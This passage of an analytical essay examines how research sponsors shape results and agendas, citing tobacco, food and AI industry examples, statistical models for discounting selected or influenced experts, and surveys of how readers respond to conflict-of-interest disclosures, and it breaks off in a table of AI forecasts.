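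Researchers can also describe edits that a funder or agency wants to keep private. Times Higher Education's *Funder review rights ‘leave researchers in impossible position’* (2026) reports the experience of Caitlin Brandenburg, whose team needed an Australian state agency's permission to interview court staff. The agency edited the results line by line to soften the wording. After the two sides compromised, it vetoed a statement disclosing that it had reviewed and edited the manuscript. The agency hadn't paid for the research, so checking the funding would not have revealed its role.

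These accounts are direct evidence that funders influence research, but they can't show how much of the gap between sponsored and independent studies this influence explains. As with outcome switching, that depends on how many of the changes turned an unfavourable result into a favourable one, which these surveys don't record. Any influence that researchers didn't notice would add to what they reported.

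*Why researchers cut corners*, based on a survey from late 2024, found no significant association between "funding pressure" and questionable research practices. This doesn't settle whether pressure from funders affects conduct, because "funding pressure" can mean either the struggle to win grants or a funder's wish for a certain answer, and the same respondents reported both the pressure and their own conduct.

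Selection makes reported pressure even harder to interpret. A sponsor that funds only researchers who already agree with it has little reason to pressure them, unlike one that funds critics. Researchers could therefore report the least pressure where the gap in results is largest. As far as the surviving letters show, Hegsted could have answered "not at all" to all seven of McCrabb's questions about his review for the sugar industry.

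## How sponsors shape which questions are studied

A sponsor can also avoid having to pressure researchers by paying only for research on convenient questions. This agenda-setting can mislead readers even if every study is accurate.

Suppose that inactivity and sugary drinks each add 1 kg to the average person's weight. Researchers run 20 studies of inactivity and two of sugary drinks, all unbiased and each with a standard error of 0.8 kg. Pooling n such studies gives a standard error of 0.8/√n kg. If both pooled estimates equal the true 1 kg, the 95% interval runs from about 0.65 to 1.35 kg for inactivity and from −0.1 to 2.1 kg for sugary drinks. A careful reviewer would be right to call the first effect established and the second unproven, even though the two effects are equal.

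A reader can guard against this by remembering that "unproven" doesn't mean "absent". But *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) describes another effect that can mislead even a perfectly rational reader. People who know that obesity is common want to explain it, and once they have one good explanation, they have less need for another.

Some invented figures show how this works. A reader starts by giving inactivity and sugary drinks a 50% chance each, independently, of being a major cause of obesity. The chance of seeing as much obesity as there is would be 10% if neither were a major cause, 80% if only one were, and 90% if both were. Having seen the obesity, the reader should believe that drinks are a major cause with probability

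$$\frac{0.8+0.9}{0.1+0.8+0.8+0.9}=0.65$$

Then a sound study proves that inactivity is a major cause. The reader's probability that drinks are a major cause falls to 0.9/(0.8 + 0.9) = 0.53, although nobody has studied drinks. If drinks are a major cause, the study's true finding has made the reader's estimate less accurate.

The effect depends on either cause being enough to make obesity common by itself. If both were usually needed, proof of one would make the other more likely. A reader who knew that a soft-drink company had picked the question could also ask why it hadn't picked the other one, and adjust their conclusion accordingly.

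### Thirty-six studies of research agendas

In 2018 Alice Fabbri, Lisa Bero and colleagues published a scoping review of 36 articles on how industry sponsorship affects research agendas. A scoping review maps the research on a subject without pooling the results. More than half of the articles were about medicine, four about tobacco, three about food and three about plant or animal biotechnology, according to *Influencing the science* (2018), a copy of a Guardian report on the blog Socialism or Your Money Back. The rest covered industries such as alcohol, chemicals and mining.

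| Kind of evidence | Articles | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Topics compared by funder | 19 | Industry favours products and activities that companies can sell |
| Internal company documents | 7 | Companies planned agendas to support their policy and legal positions |
| Surveys and interviews | 10 | Researchers linked industry money to more applied, commercial work |

Food companies tend to fund research on single nutrients, which they can add to products and advertise, rather than on whole diets, as the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) explains. Research funded by the gambling industry tends to emphasise the psychology and genes of addicted gamblers, Bero said in a talk summarised in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). The pattern also appears in newer industries.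 *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* describes how cannabis companies have sponsored Canadian university chairs in subjects such as the drug's medicinal potential and the genetics of growing it in cold climates.

The review's evidence about cause is weak. A difference in topics between sponsored and other research is as ambiguous as a difference in results, because a nutrient researcher may have been the one to approach the food company. Internal documents are good evidence of what companies intended but weaker evidence that they succeeded. Interviews, like surveys about pressure, miss any influence that researchers didn't notice. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* reports that earlier investigations disagree about whether ties with industry skew university research at all.

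*Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* (2017) compared the topics of obesity cohort studies, which follow people over time, and found no significant difference between those with and without industry funding. But few of the studies disclosed food-industry money, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference.

It isn't necessarily harmful for companies and public funders to support research on different topics. If companies test new drugs while public funders cover prevention, the literature as a whole may be well balanced. The difference does harm when nobody pays for research on the questions that companies avoid.

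### Tobacco companies and the other causes of disease

American tobacco companies founded a joint research committee in 1954, as evidence against smoking accumulated. O'Connor and Freeborn describe how the industry promoted research on other causes of lung disease, including asbestos, air pollution and coal smoke. Its committee publicised Wilhelm Hueper, a cancer researcher who often testified that asbestos, not smoking, had made patients ill. The industry also sent physicians its own newsletter on tobacco and health, according to another talk in the National Academies proceedings. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, so a good deal of this research was true and useful.

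The tobacco industry later financed the Center for Indoor Air Research, which awarded grants in two ways. Scientists reviewed some proposals, while tobacco executives approved others directly. According to Bero, the projects the executives approved dealt with second-hand smoke, and the industry used them in court. The peer-reviewed projects examined questions such as whether carpets gave off harmful fumes or whether office plants improved the air. Reviewers could pick the best of these proposals, but their review did not redirect the centre's published research to second-hand smoke.

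*Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing* describes a similar strategy for asthma. In the 1990s Philip Morris cited research that linked children's breathing problems to damp homes, infections, heredity and cooking with gas. The centre then funded its own asthma and allergy research. In a 1997 draft document, the reasons given were that asthma was increasing, especially in inner cities, and could be fatal. A health charity might have given the same reasons, so a reader would have to see Philip Morris's talking points to suspect another motive.

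In *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate*, a 1990s feature in Science, researchers who took tobacco money defended it by saying that it supported first-class, peer-reviewed work and came without conditions. Critics replied that the industry could use even independent research to suggest that the dangers of smoking were in doubt. Both could be right, because a researcher's independence protects a study's results from the sponsor's influence but doesn't stop the sponsor from funding some questions more than others.

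More recent figures are harder to interpret. Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues (2024), in *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, found 3,186 articles with tobacco-industry funding from 2008 to early 2022. Chemistry was the most common subject, and public and occupational health made up less than 2% of the subject labels. But China's state tobacco company funded 37% of the articles, and a company that grows and processes tobacco has ordinary reasons to fund chemistry research.

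### Coca-Cola and exercise

Serôdio, McKee and Stuckler (2018), in *Coca-Cola*, found 389 articles from 2008 to 2016 whose funding statements acknowledged money from the company or certain affiliates. They ran the abstracts through a topic model, a program that groups texts by the words they share. More than half of the articles were about energy balance (calories eaten against calories used), physical activity, diabetes or obesity. A paper on diabetes could be about exercise or diet, so this figure doesn't measure how many articles emphasised exercise over diet. The study also had no comparison group of articles with other funding.

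*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that, in a separate analysis of food-industry projects, 40% concerned lack of physical activity and 10% concerned highly processed foods. However, only Coca-Cola and a cocoa research centre run by Mars had disclosed enough detail for the analysis, so the 40% may reflect one company more than the industry.

Emails show Coca-Cola choosing topics more directly. In return for its money, the company got two panels at a 2012 congress on physical activity and public health, one on sedentary behaviour and one on the future of physical activity policy. *Big food and drink sponsorship of conferences and speakers* quotes Rhona Applebaum of Coca-Cola, who wrote that the company had "no part in designing other than suggesting a topic area". A company memo from the same year had denied any involvement in topic areas. *How Coca-Cola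 Shaped the International Congress on Physical Activity and Public Health* finds that Applebaum also helped select what the company's sponsored researchers would present in 2012 and 2014.

A sponsor can suggest a panel without changing what anyone studies. The most prolific author in Serôdio's sample was a former president of the American College of Sports Medicine, who had received about $5.4 million from Coca-Cola for work on energy balance. He was probably interested in exercise before Coca-Cola funded him.

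### Redirecting researchers or finding them

A sponsor can change the literature without changing what anyone studies, by paying for more work from researchers already on its preferred topic. Suppose that ten exercise researchers and ten diet researchers each publish two papers a year. A company could double the exercise researchers' output, giving 40 papers on exercise and 20 on diet. Or it could persuade five diet researchers to switch to exercise, giving 30 and 10. Exercise papers outnumber diet papers in both cases, but only the switch reduces the amount of research on diet. Extra output from favoured researchers also helped to change the field in Holman and Bruner's simulation.

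To tell these apart, economists can follow the same researchers through a change in funding that they did not choose. Babina, He and colleagues, in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, did this with grant records from 22 American universities for 2001 to 2017. They looked for temporary cuts of at least 40% in federal funding for a narrow field, and compared researchers in that field with researchers whose fields had no such cut:

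$$\text{effect}=(Y^{\text{cut}}_{\text{after}}-Y^{\text{cut}}_{\text{before}})-(Y^{\text{other}}_{\text{after}}-Y^{\text{other}}_{\text{before}})$$

Here Y is an outcome such as the number of papers or patents. Someone who has always done commercial work adds nothing to the first bracket, so lasting interests can't produce the effect. The second bracket removes changes that affected everyone. The comparison would be misleading if the two groups would have followed different trends without the cuts, but Babina and colleagues found no sign of different trends before the cuts.

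After a cut, researchers' private funding rose by 29% in fields that received any, while their total funding fell by 14%. They published about 15% fewer papers, and the lost papers tended to be more basic and more often cited. Their chance of being named on a patent roughly doubled. When a private company owned the patent, that company was also funding the research in over 40% of cases, compared with 1.6% expected by chance.

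This is much better evidence of cause than a comparison of topics by funder, because the same people changed what they produced. But the researchers also had less money overall, so the evidence doesn't isolate the effect of private money. Less money alone would hardly explain more patents, so Babina and colleagues think the change of funder mattered, mainly through contracts that give companies rights over the results. Companies could also choose which of the affected researchers to fund, and they may have picked those with something to patent.

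The outcomes also measure the type of output rather than its topic. A chemist who patents a compound instead of publishing it may still be studying the same question. Babina and colleagues cite two health-science studies, by Myers and by Byrski and colleagues, which found that funding and market opportunities have relatively little effect on which topics researchers pursue. If that holds more widely, sponsors probably shape agendas less by redirecting established researchers than by helping those already working on a topic that suits the sponsor to do more.

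### What AI companies and universities publish

AI companies fund research on their own products and employ many of the people who do it. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classified 1,178 of them as research on safety or reliability. A paper with authors at several institutions counted partly towards each.

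By this count, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on testing models and on training them to behave as intended, which is called alignment. Universities did most of the research on ethics and bias.

Strauss and colleagues then searched all the titles and abstracts for words linked to high-risk uses and problems of deployed systems, such as "clinician", "misinformation" and "hallucinations". They found such words in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers, and concluded that companies "severely neglect" these risks. Dividing their counts by each group's total output gives a more mixed picture:

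| Area | University papers (per 1,000) | Company papers (per 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (15) | 9 (6) |
| Misinformation | 53 (15) | 8 (5) |
| Finance | 36 (10) | 9 (6) |
| Accuracy | 28 (8) | 24 (16) |
| Disclosure, behaviour, commerce and copyright | 50 (14) | 20 (13) |

The companies published less on medicine, misinformation and finance, about the same on the last group, and twice as much on accuracy. Customers pay for accuracy, so the pattern is still consistent with a commercial agenda, but not with a general neglect of deployed systems.

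The keywords are also a rough guide to which papers study deployment. A search for them picks up a laboratory test of a model on financial text but misses a study of real user logs that uses none of the words. Strauss and colleagues work at a project on AI disclosure and recommend that companies disclose more data, so their choice of keywords deserves the same scrutiny as a company's choice of topics.

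One defense of the companies is that people study what they have the access and means to study. This explains some of the pattern well, since companies have the models and computing power for alignment research, while universities often have hospitals. But companies also hold the user logs and incident reports that outside researchers lack, so access doesn't explain why they publish so little about deployed systems.

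Companies may be doing this research without publishing it. Strauss and colleagues point out that detailed logs could expose a company to lawsuits, and that keeping them private is economically rational. It is therefore impossible to tell from a count of papers whether a question went unstudied or the results were withheld. Self-selection could also explain the pattern. Strauss and colleagues attribute the focus on models partly to researchers' concern about catastrophic risk, which many may have held before a company hired them.

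Researchers often move between universities and AI companies, so comparing the same people's papers before and after a move would be a better test of the employer's influence. If their topics changed only after they joined a company, and changed back when they left, the employer would be the likely cause. This test would still cover only published work. The companies' choices also matter beyond their own staff, since their papers received about 120,000 citations and the universities' papers received 79,000, even though the companies published fewer than half as many.

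### Why the usual checks miss it

As with drug trials, a study can pass a risk-of-bias assessment and still address a question that suits its sponsor. Preregistration doesn't prevent this, because it only commits researchers to a plan for studying the question they chose. Reanalysis can correct a study's answer, but it requires data that somebody has already collected. For example, a trial of exercise could pass all three checks even though nobody had run a trial of sugary drinks.

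The study designs that best isolate influence on results can't measure how sponsors affect the choice of question. Oostrom and Rao both held the question fixed so that it couldn't explain the results, which also removed any effect the sponsor had on the question. Trial registers don't fill this gap, because they can reveal studies that were registered but never published, but not studies that nobody proposed.

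To see the gap, a reviewer needs a list of questions written by someone other than the sponsors. In Britain, for example, the James Lind Alliance brings patients and clinicians together to rank the unanswered questions about treatment that matter most to them. A reviewer could compare such a list with the studies each funder supports. The list would still reflect the priorities of the people who made it. *Frameworks to identify research gaps* also found that existing methods vary and often leave unclear how gaps are investigated or research needs are ranked.

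Funders' records would be more useful for establishing why sponsored research focuses on certain questions. Rejected applications would show whether a company turned down good proposals on sugary drinks or never received any, and drafts of funded applications would show whether the research question changed after the company read them. Bero wants authors to disclose a sponsor's role in choosing the question, which most funding statements leave out.

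Drug companies in Italy must pay 5% of their marketing budgets into an independently run research fund, Fabbri told The Guardian. This may allow a natural comparison between the fund's projects and those that the same companies sponsor directly, because industry money pays for both but different people choose the questions.

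## How far to discount a selected expert and an influenced one

Most readers see a report and the name of whoever paid for it, but not the sponsor's letters or a list of the questions the sponsor avoided, and they have to decide how much to believe. They can correct the report's estimate, give it less weight, or both. Selection and influence can require the same correction but different weights.

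### A report with a lean

Let T be the true value of something, such as a drug's advantage over placebo in percentage points. An expert reports

$$R=T+L+e$$

where L is the expert's lean, which is the same whoever pays, and e is the chance error in this particular report. Assume that leans across the profession follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If the sponsor's money also shifts the report by a fixed amount b, the expert reports T + L + b + e.

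Now suppose that a sponsor can tell how n experts lean and hires the most favourable one. With two experts, the larger lean is the average of the two plus half the distance between them:

$$\max(L_1,L_2)=\frac{L_1+L_2}{2}+\frac{|L_1-L_2|}{2}$$

The first term averages zero. The second averages σ/√π, or 0.56σ. Numerical integration gives the values for larger n:

| Experts the sponsor chooses from | Expected lean of the one hired (in σ) | Standard deviation of that lean (in σ) |
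|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.59 |

Suppose σ is 2 points and the chance error has a standard deviation of 1 point. A company that hires the most favourable of five experts gets a report that is 2.3 points too high on average, even if payment has no influence on what the expert writes. A second company hires the first expert it meets, and its money raises the reported figure by 2.3 points. If the drug's advantage is 10 points in either report, the reader should correct it to 7.7, whether or not the selected expert is sincere.

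### The same correction but a different weight

The last column of the table implies that a selected expert deserves more weight than an influenced one, provided the reader knows how the sponsor chose. The lean most favorable to the sponsor out of five varies less than a lean picked at random, so the reader can correct for it quite precisely. In the example, the corrected report has a standard deviation of 1.7 points for the selected expert and 2.2 for the influenced one, so the selected expert deserves about 1.8 times as much weight. If the sponsor's money sways some experts more than others, the influenced expert deserves even less weight.

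Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, proved a general version of this result. They compared how informative a random observation and the highest of several are to a reader who has to make a decision. If the noise follows a bell curve, the highest observation is more informative, and it becomes almost perfectly informative as the number of candidates grows without limit. If the noise is exponential, which has a longer upper tail, the highest observation is less informative. Picking the highest of five then raises the noise's standard deviation by 21%, because the selected expert may be only a little enthusiastic or extremely so. Selection therefore makes a report more useful only in professions with few extreme members.

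The reader also has to know how many experts the company chose from. If it chose from ten and the reader assumes five, the corrected estimate is still about 0.75 points too high. *Persuasion Bias in Science* tested a related model in the laboratory and found that the people judging the research departed significantly from the theory's predictions. The researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample, though the theory predicted that this would sometimes hurt them. Real readers may therefore correct too little.

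The expert mining that Robertson described can make an expert's report uninformative. Gelbach (2014), in *Expert Mining and Required Disclosure*, considers a defendant who keeps hiring experts until one testifies that some soil is clean. Even if each expert honestly runs one test that misses contamination only 25% of the time, the chance that at least one of sixteen experts finds contaminated soil clean is 99%. If the defendant can keep hiring, the court will hear that the soil is clean whether or not it is, so the testimony carries no information.

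Di Tillio's reader learns something because the number of candidates is fixed and the highest observation still depends on the truth. Gelbach's court sees only a favourable verdict that was certain to arrive. Disclosing how many experts the defendant hired, and what they found, would restore the information. Suppose that a test wrongly reports contamination 5% of the time and misses it 20% of the time. If the court thinks both possibilities equally likely and then sees one result each way, the probability that the soil is clean is

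$$\frac{0.05\times0.95}{0.05\times0.95+0.80\times0.20}=0.23$$

If one expert finds contamination and another doesn't, the two results together are still evidence of contamination, because false alarms are rarer than misses. A plaintiff whose first expert found nothing could therefore still gain from hiring a second, so disclosure reduces the incentive to consult more experts but doesn't remove it.

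Disclosing how many experts were consulted is less useful when experts differ because of their opinions rather than by chance. Gelbach notes that a company in an antitrust case can read what economists have already published and approach only the one it likes. The company has then consulted only one expert, although it chose from the whole profession. Sponsors of research can choose researchers in the same way.

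### Telling the two apart

Whether releasing a study's data helps depends on when the bias entered. Readers who have the data can rerun the analysis and undo a convenient choice of model, as happened with Study 329. But if a trial of heart drugs lasted two weeks and counted irregular heartbeats, no reanalysis will show how many patients would have died within a year. A selected expert's bias may affect only the analysis, while influence may affect the measurements.

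An article in ProMarket gives a possible example of bias in the measurements. Using Oostrom's data on antidepressants, its author found a larger sponsorship effect for drugs with more common and distinctive side effects. Physicians can tell from such side effects which patients are taking the drug, and the author concludes that sponsorship then affects how they rate those patients. But the pattern doesn't prove influence, because a company could also have picked physicians who already believed in its drug. Releasing the data wouldn't remove the bias in either case, because the ratings would be the same. *Addressing Industry-Funded Research with Criteria for Objectivity* (2022) similarly finds that transparency and reproducibility have significant limits for industry-funded research, and puts more hope in effective criticism.

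An expert's work for other clients is more useful for separating selection from influence. Suppose the expert made nine earlier estimates without the sponsor's money, and later evidence showed that they were 2.3 points too high on average. If each had a chance error of 1 point, the standard error of that average is 0.33. The reader can then subtract 2.3 points from anything this expert writes, including work done on a public grant, without knowing how many candidates the sponsor considered. If the expert's only bias came from the sponsor's money, the earlier estimates would be right on average, and a reader who relied on them would leave the full 2.3-point error in the sponsored estimate.

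The true values are often never established, so researchers look for a comparison group with similar tastes. In *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?*, Dellavigna and Hermle examined film reviews in newspapers and magazines owned by the same company as the studio. They matched on reported preferences to separate the effect of the conflict of interest from that of shared taste, and found no bias towards the owner's films.

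Hiring more experts helps less than their number suggests. If the company picks each of ten experts as the most favourable of a fresh group of five, averaging their reports removes most of the chance error but leaves the 2.3-point lean they share. A reader who doesn't correct for this lean will typically be wrong by 2.4 points (the root mean square error), compared with 2.9 for one such expert and 2.2 for one picked at random. Ten selected experts who agree are therefore a slightly worse guide than one who wasn't selected. Influence that shifts every report by the same amount has a similar effect.

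Selection and influence differ when the pool of experts is small. A company that hires five of ten available experts has to accept some who lean only slightly its way, so the average lean falls from 1.54σ for the first expert to 0.74σ for all five. If it hires all ten, selection adds nothing to the average lean, but influence could still shift every report.

### People who join a camp because of the evidence

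So far the sponsor's experts have differed from others only in their leans. But people may also take a side because they know the evidence better. Suppose 100 experts have read the published trials of a drug and estimate its advantage at 4 points. Twenty of them then study a large set of patient records that the others haven't read, and correctly conclude that the advantage is 10. They now think well of the drug, so they agree to work with its manufacturer.

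The company's experts report estimates 6 points higher than everyone else's, and none of that gap is lean. A reader who subtracts 6 points throws away the best evidence available. The correction a reader should make is

$$E[L+e\mid \text{chosen},T]$$

which is the average lean and error among experts chosen in this way, for a given truth. It is zero if people join because of how much they have read and their reading is accurate on average. Such experts deserve more weight than others because their errors are smaller.

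A selected expert still needs some discount if the company picks experts for their answers. Among five experts with no leans, the one with the highest estimate has probably overestimated by chance, on average by 1.16 times the standard deviation of the experts' errors. This correction is small if the experts are well informed.

Suppose twenty of a hundred experts estimate an effect of 10 and the other eighty estimate 4. The twenty may have learned something from patient records that the others haven't seen, or they may just be optimists who read the same trials as everyone else. The best way to find out is to show the records to the eighty. If they also move to 10, the twenty knew something, but if they stay at 4, optimism becomes the more likely explanation. Until then, a reader who thinks both explanations equally likely, and trusts the majority's estimate if the cause is optimism, should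 settle on 7. A company's claim that its evidence is confidential may be true, but confidentiality also lets it hide unfavourable results.

Selection on method is easier to judge because a paper usually describes its method. The majority's method isn't necessarily right, though. The correction of 2.3 points depends on researchers' leans averaging zero across the profession, but in the 1980s most heart researchers came to rely on a misleading measure. A sponsor that had searched for the most unusual cardiologist might have found one who used a better measure by counting deaths.

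Companies also select for ability. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* (Leuz, Malani and colleagues, 2023) coded the disclosures in more than 17,000 articles from seven medical journals. Articles with a disclosed conflict had over two and a half times as many citations as those without. Controlling for the quality of authors and articles shrank the gap but didn't eliminate it. Citations measure attention more than accuracy, though, and some of the gap may exist because industry money makes important studies possible. If companies do hire abler researchers, those researchers should make smaller chance errors, but they may lean just as far. A reader should then subtract the lean in full and give more weight to what remains.

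### Should the source matter at all?

Logicians usually call it a fallacy to reject an argument because of who made it. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues took a similar position in their 2012 experiment on how doctors read drug trials. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012), at Harvard Law School, reports their view that readers should judge a trial's credibility mainly by its rigor, not by who funded it. A columnist in The National likewise argues that a conflict of interest doesn't make a report useless and that people should read it before dismissing it.

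The opposing view is that the source matters when readers can't check the work. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* lists faults that a reader of a published trial can hardly detect, such as withheld data, unpublished negative findings and ghostwriting. If these are more common in industry-funded work, it is rational to discount that work, although examples of misconduct aren't enough to tell how much more common they are.

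In the model, each view is right about a different part of a report. A reader who can check every step of a proof can ignore the author's lean, because any error is visible in the proof. If the reader sees only the number R, the source is some of the best evidence about L and b. Most research papers fall between these cases, since a reader can see the dose and the comparator but not the analyses that the authors dropped. So the discount for the source should apply only to what the reader couldn't check.

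Readers can easily count the same fault twice. Suppose 1.5 of the 2.3 points usually subtracted for sponsorship come from a weak comparator that the paper describes. A reader who corrects for the comparator and then subtracts all 2.3 points has removed 3.8 points, which is 1.5 too many. Oostrom's estimate that sponsorship accounts for 49% of a drug's average lead already holds the comparator fixed, but the Cochrane risk ratios mostly don't.

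Judging each argument apart from its source also fails when someone chose which arguments to present. A lobbyist can offer ten sound arguments and omit an eleventh that outweighs them. Checking the ten won't reveal the omission, but knowing that a lobbyist wrote them gives the reader a reason to look for missing arguments.

### What readers do when they learn who paid

Kesselheim and colleagues sent 269 American internists summaries of trials of three made-up drugs. They varied the trials' rigour and whether the summary named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health or no funder. The doctors recognised the differences in rigour, but The Incidental Economist reports that they also found industry-funded trials less credible than the others at the same level of rigour. They were half as willing to prescribe a drug tested in an industry-funded trial as one tested in a publicly funded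 trial, according to *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025).

The doctors knew the experiment was about funding, as NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) points out, so some may have shown more scepticism than they would in practice. Two European experiments hid their purpose. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, used an invented antipsychotic, and Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, used the abstracts of 75 real trials.

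| | Readers | Knew the purpose? | Effect of disclosing industry money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kesselheim and colleagues | 269 American internists | Yes | Lower credibility at the same level of rigour |
| Tijdink and colleagues | 395 Dutch psychiatrists | No | 0.12 points lower on a 10-point scale (not significant) |
| Buffel du Vaure and colleagues, funding only | 236 French general practitioners | No | 0.2 points higher out of 10 (−0.6 to 1.0) |
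| Buffel du Vaure and colleagues, funding and authors' conflicts | 236 French general practitioners | No | 0.4 points lower out of 10 (−1.3 to 0.4) |

The Dutch psychiatrists gave an average of 8 out of 10 to the statement that a drug company can influence results, but they may not have applied this belief to the abstract in front of them. Another possibility is that readers of a trial of a new drug assume that a company paid for it, so they learn nothing new from the disclosure. The psychiatrists found positive results 0.81 points less credible than negative ones, whoever had paid, so they may already have been discounting positive results for new drugs.

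Actual citations also suggest a small discount. Leuz and colleagues counted citations to earlier articles by authors who disclosed a conflict for the first time after journals tightened their rules. These fell by up to 7% compared with citations to matched authors who disclosed nothing, and by more for review articles. The discount on the article that contains the disclosure could well be larger.

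### The 39% discount in economics

Barrios and colleagues surveyed academic economists and 1,500 members of the American public. Each participant read nine short descriptions of findings, said how much they believed each one, and then learned of a possible conflict of interest. Trust fell by 28% on average.

That fall understates the gap between conflicted and clean papers if readers already suspected a conflict. Let r be the fall in trust and λ the share of papers that readers expect to be conflicted. Barrios and colleagues calculate the discount on a conflicted paper, relative to an identical one without a conflict, as

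$$D=\frac{r}{1-\lambda(1-r)}$$

They set λ at 0.39, the share of articles in the *American Economic Review* from 2019 to 2023 with a potential conflict. With r at 0.28, D is 39%.

Critics writing in ProMarket question the assumption about the frequency of conflicts. D would be 28% if readers expected no conflicts and 66% if they expected them in 80% of papers. Participants learned at the start that the survey was about conflicts of interest, so they may have expected far more conflicts than an ordinary reader of the journal would. The value of r is also uncertain, because participants answered in words, and Barrios and colleagues counted "somewhat" less trust as a 20% fall and "seriously" less as a 50% fall.

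Comparisons within the survey depend less on these choices. A consulting fee of $10,000 reduced trust by 37%, and a fee of $1 million by 44%. Barrios and colleagues think this small difference fits motivated reasoning better than the idea that researchers sell their results. It also fits selection, since a company's choice of an expert is evidence of which way the expert leans, whatever the fee. Trust fell most, by 52%, when a company that supplied the data could review the paper before release. When the company had waived that right, trust rose by 12%. Readers were therefore responding to the sponsor's power over the report as well as to its money.

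Economists discounted papers with conflicts of interest less in their own field. When a paper on a trading strategy was by an author who had received $1 million in consulting fees, trust fell by 15% among financial economists and 36% among specialists in industrial organisation, who study competition between firms. For a paper on supermarket mergers by a paid expert witness, trust fell less among the specialists in industrial organisation. Barrios and colleagues conclude that economists underestimate bias among close colleagues. But specialists can also check more of the work in their own field, so they should discount it less, and the survey can't distinguish these explanations.

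### Do the discounts match the bias?

Barrios and colleagues compared their results with research by Fabo and colleagues on quantitative easing, in which central banks buy bonds to stimulate the economy. All the papers with central-bank authors found a significant effect on output, compared with half of the others. Barrios and colleagues treated this difference as bias in their model and calculated that trust should fall by 16%. The closest case in the survey was an expert witness for the US Department of Justice, in whom trust fell by 14.5%.

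The match is weaker than it looks, because a litigation expert isn't much like a central banker. The discount also depends on whether the reader wants to know if an effect exists or how large it is. The peak effect on output is 0.28 on a standardised scale in the central-bank papers and 0.11 in the others. A reader who treated that whole gap as bias would cut the central banks' estimate by 61%, even though trust that an effect exists should fall by only 16%. Oostrom's 49% also concerns the size of an effect, so readers can't compare it directly with the 39% discount. Central bankers may also have found larger effects because they understand monetary policy better, in which case the right correction would be smaller.

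The Cochrane risk ratio of 1.27 for drug trials can be put on the same scale as D. Suppose again that half of all candidate drugs work, and that an independent trial is favourable for 90% of those that work and 10% of the rest. A favourable independent trial then means a 90% chance that the drug works. If sponsors' influence turned 27% of unfavourable results into favourable ones, the risk ratio would be 1.27 and a favourable sponsored trial would mean a 73% chance that the drug works. The discount would be 1 − 0.73/0.90, or 19%.

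In the earlier example of a company that only screened its drugs, the risk ratio was also 1.27. But two thirds of the drugs that company tested worked, so a drug with a favourable sponsored trial has a 95% chance of working, and the reader should trust that trial slightly more than an independent one. In the survey, trust fell by more than 40% in the two natural science cases, one of which was a drug trial. That is over twice the discount that even the pure-influence version would justify.

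Barrios and colleagues recommend systematically discounting papers with conflicts of interest in literature reviews, court cases and promotions, using their figures as a first benchmark. Those figures measure how much readers distrust a conflict, not how much it biases results. A uniform discount would also treat a company that screened its drugs well the same as one that changed its results. Records of what a company tested and dropped before the trial would help a reviewer tell the two apart.

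## Forecasts about AI: who makes them and what can be separated

A forecast about AI is harder to discount for bias than a drug trial, because nobody knows the true answer yet and most people who know enough to forecast well have a stake in it. Their interests don't all favor the same answer.

| Group | What could favour bold or alarming forecasts | What could favour cautious or reassuring ones |
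|---|---|---|
| AI company staff | Fast progress raises the value of their shares, and danger makes a product look powerful | Talk of danger invites regulation |
| Safety researchers | Grants and jobs depend on the risk being serious | Companies can withdraw access, and a false alarm costs credibility |
| Academic computer scientists | A fast-moving field attracts money and students | New systems may make their own methods obsolete |
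| Economists | A dramatic forecast gets attention | Colleagues may think a forecast far from the historical trend naive |
| Professional forecasters | An early call that proves right makes a reputation | Staying close to past rates is usually safe, and AI could replace them |

The AI companies have the most money at stake. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock-market listings. Yet White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, writes in a letter that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for companies to slow down and now wants a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. A cynic could call this advertising or an attempt to hold back rivals, but Amodei may also believe it, and the limit would bind his own company too.

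Once a forecast is public, almost anyone can find a stake that would explain it, so a stake is useful evidence only if people could have used it to predict the forecast's direction in advance. Self-selection is also likely in every group, because someone who expected AI to stall had little reason to join an AI company or spend a career trying to prevent an AI catastrophe.

### How far the groups differ

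The widest gap concerns catastrophe. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. Months of discussion did little to close the gap.

Selection fits this gap well. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But the experts also knew more about AI, and superforecasters tend to start from how often similar things have happened, which gives a low estimate for something that has never happened. The tournament didn't vary anyone's pay or employer, so it can't show whether either influenced the forecasts.

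The Institute's current project, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, puts questions to the same people roughly every month. Its 339 experts include 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, and the rest are computer scientists and people from the AI industry. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer too. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives median forecasts from late 2025:

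| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
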